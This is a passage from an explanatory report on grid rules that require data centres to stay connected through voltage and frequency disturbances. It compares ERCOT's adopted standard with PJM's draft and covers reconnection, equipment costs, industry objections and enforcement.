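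Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a proposal in November. In August, a PJM manager expected this first set of standards to omit minimum ride-through values, which would follow in 2027. Until then, the concrete values come from the regional grid operators.

### The required response

The Texas utility commission approved ERCOT's standard on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. PJM circulated its *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) in September and filed its own proposal with FERC on 16 November. The table shows how long a data centre has to stay connected under the Texas standard, with values from ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), and under PJM's September draft.

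| Voltage, compared with normal | ERCOT, adopted | PJM, September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Above 120% | may leave | may leave |
| 110–120% | 1 s | 1 s |
| 90–110% | indefinitely | indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 s | 2 s |
| 50–80% | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 35–50% | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Below 35% | 0.15 s | 0.25 s |

The longest dip in Virginia in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so both sets of rules would have required the data centres to ride through each dip.

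A data centre that stays connected may still reduce its demand during a voltage dip. In a shallow dip, it may do so in proportion to the voltage. In a deep one, below 50% of normal, it may reduce demand as far as it needs to. In both cases, at least 90% of the earlier demand must return within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A battery UPS can therefore still protect the computers during a dip, as long as it switches them back to grid power promptly. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, proposes one second instead of two, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026).

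PJM's draft also limits the current a data centre draws during a dip to 150% of the normal maximum, for no longer than half a second. Computer power supplies are designed to keep their power constant, so they draw more current when the voltage falls, which can pull the voltage down further. At 80% of normal voltage, constant power takes 125% of the normal current, and at 50% it would take 200%.

Both documents require data centres to stay connected indefinitely while the grid's frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. Outside that range, they must stay connected for 299 seconds at frequencies down to 57.5 Hz or up to 63.0 Hz in Texas, and down to 57.0 Hz or up to 61.8 Hz under PJM's draft. The peak of 60.047 Hz in 2024 was far inside the range that requires indefinite connection.

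The rules differ more on repeated dips, which caused most of the loss in 2024. PJM's draft does not let a data centre disconnect just because it has counted a certain number of dips. Equipment that cannot do without a counter must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which just covers the six dips that occurred within 82 seconds in 2024. Dominion, the utility in northern Virginia, also requires large customers to withstand six attempts to switch a line back on. But AEP, another utility in PJM's area, requires data centres to withstand only two consecutive voltage disturbances. A data centre that disconnects at the third dip could meet AEP's rule and still behave as the data centres did in 2024.

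### Returning after a transfer

Data centres can safely return all at once within two seconds because power plants are still generating enough to supply them. After nine minutes, as in July 2026, operators have already reduced generation. If 3,800 MW of demand then returned at once, the earlier surplus would become a shortage of the same size.

Data centres that have moved to backup power should therefore return in stages, as the heat pumps did in the field test when operators released them at different times. If 3,800 MW came back evenly over an hour, demand would rise by about 63 MW per minute. The owners who wait longest bear the cost, because they burn more diesel.

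The data centres that disconnected in 2024 reconnected without significant problems, but NERC warned that an uncontrolled return could cause trouble in future. It recommended that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. FERC criticised PJM in June 2026 for having no such limits in its terms of service, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). PJM plans to develop them in early 2027, so its November proposal would require data centres to stay connected but does not yet cover how they reconnect.

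### Why different settings would not be enough

Data centres should all stay connected through a voltage dip, rather than have staggered settings for when they leave. A data centre that disconnects creates a surplus of power and does nothing to repair the faulty line. Germany staggered the settings of its older solar inverters, but those inverters reduce a surplus by switching off.

If the 1,260 MW that left at the third dip had been split into five equal groups, with counters set to three, four, five, six and seven dips within a minute, the first group would have left at the third dip, the second at the fourth, and the other three would have stayed. The loss would have fallen to 504 MW, in two steps of 252 MW. Setting every counter to five would have prevented the loss.

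Different voltage thresholds would have achieved even less. If the data centres had disconnected at thresholds ranging from 50% to 90% of normal voltage, a dip to 40% would have fallen below every threshold.

Waiting before the transfer would have kept more buildings connected, whether or not the delay was random. With random delays spread evenly between zero and one second, only about 7% of the buildings would have transferred before a dip of 0.066 seconds ended. A fixed delay of a quarter of a second, with batteries supplying the computers in the meantime, would have kept every building connected.

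A common requirement is also easier to plan for than varied settings, which a grid company would have to track for every building as owners replace equipment. As long as the data centres comply, the company can assume that demand will be back two seconds after the dip. Neither operator has much field experience of compliance yet, and in Texas a wrong setting may not be discovered until it causes an actual failure.

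However, the common requirement creates a new shared threshold at the limits set in the table. If every manufacturer builds equipment that withstands a deep voltage dip for exactly 0.25 seconds, a fault that lasts 0.3 seconds could still disconnect all of it. Such faults should be rarer than those that disconnect data centres today, but the lost load could be larger. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computational loads and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

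Different settings could be useful beyond the required minimum. For frequency, ERCOT requires protection devices to let a data centre stay connected past that minimum for as long as its equipment allows. Since equipment differs, the sites would probably not all disconnect at the same point. This keeps the required response to ordinary disturbances uniform while allowing some variety in extreme ones.

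### Equipment, cost and waiting time

The batteries should not be a major obstacle. A 100 MW data centre uses about 63 kWh if it runs on batteries during a 0.25-second dip and for two seconds afterwards. Six such dips use 375 kWh. A battery that can power the same data centre for one minute while a generator starts already holds about 1,670 kWh.

The expense for data centres probably comes from controls and power supplies that cannot return to the grid quickly enough. Rotary systems are the clearest example, since staff usually switch them back by hand. The impact estimate attached to the Texas standard covers additional ERCOT staff, at $600,000 to $750,000 a year, but not data centres' own costs.

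Cooling is harder to keep running than computers, because pumps and compressors are sensitive to voltage and a UPS may not supply them. ERCOT and PJM let cooling equipment switch off when the voltage falls below 35% of normal. Some of the Virginia dips were that deep, so a compliant data centre could still have shed part of its demand.

New projects may also have to wait longer. ERCOT now checks ride-through as part of a quarterly study. A data centre that wants to connect between October and December 2026 had to submit its information before 1 May. Missing that date would postpone the connection to the next quarter, which could cost the owner far more than adjusting a counter.

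### Objections from industry

In Texas, the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, asked ERCOT to apply the voltage rules only to computing equipment or to 70% of a site's load (Gravois, 2026, *NOGRR Comments*). This would save its members money on cooling systems. But if 30% of the demand in the 2026 event had been allowed to disconnect, the grid could still have lost about 1,140 MW. The exception for cooling during very deep voltage dips gives the coalition part of what it wanted.

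Opponents also doubted that suitable technology was available. ERCOT (2026) replies that modern power systems can meet the thresholds and that it took account of industry advice on feasibility. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because data centre owners would pay for new equipment, while ERCOT has to keep the grid stable but would not pay for the equipment.

In a third dispute, the Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, who represent large industrial users, and the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, questioned whether ERCOT may impose reliability rules on customers at all. The industrial users proposed replacing "requirements" with "guidance". The Blockchain Council and two energy companies, Vistra and Intersect, also argued that the rules applied retroactively. Bigbee (2026), in *NOGRR Comments*, rejects both arguments on ERCOT's behalf. After the rules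 were approved, the Data Center Coalition still maintained that the state commission was better placed than ERCOT to act, and E&E News wrote in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that lawsuits might follow.

Voluntary guidance would be cheaper for owners, but it is a weak remedy because leaving the grid early protects the owner and leaves everyone else worse off, as with the Spanish plants.

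The exemption date is also commercially important. Texas exempts sites that were running by 14 November 2025, or that had signed their agreements and met further conditions by then, unless they later make a major change. The Data Center Coalition first proposed a cut-off of 1 January 2027 and later 30 June 2026, and Vistra proposed 10 July 2026, all of which would have exempted more projects. ERCOT kept its own date, but it may ask exempt sites to reduce their demand at times.

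Enforcement in Texas is gradual. After a failure, the owner has 90 days to report the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and, once ERCOT has approved the plan, normally 180 to carry it out. A wrong setting could stay in place for about a year, though ERCOT can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk.

PJM's proposal is stricter with existing sites. If FERC accepts it, the rules take effect on 16 January 2027, and data centres of 50 MW or more already running have one year to comply. The September draft would also let PJM demand compliance within 90 days from a site that threatens grid stability.
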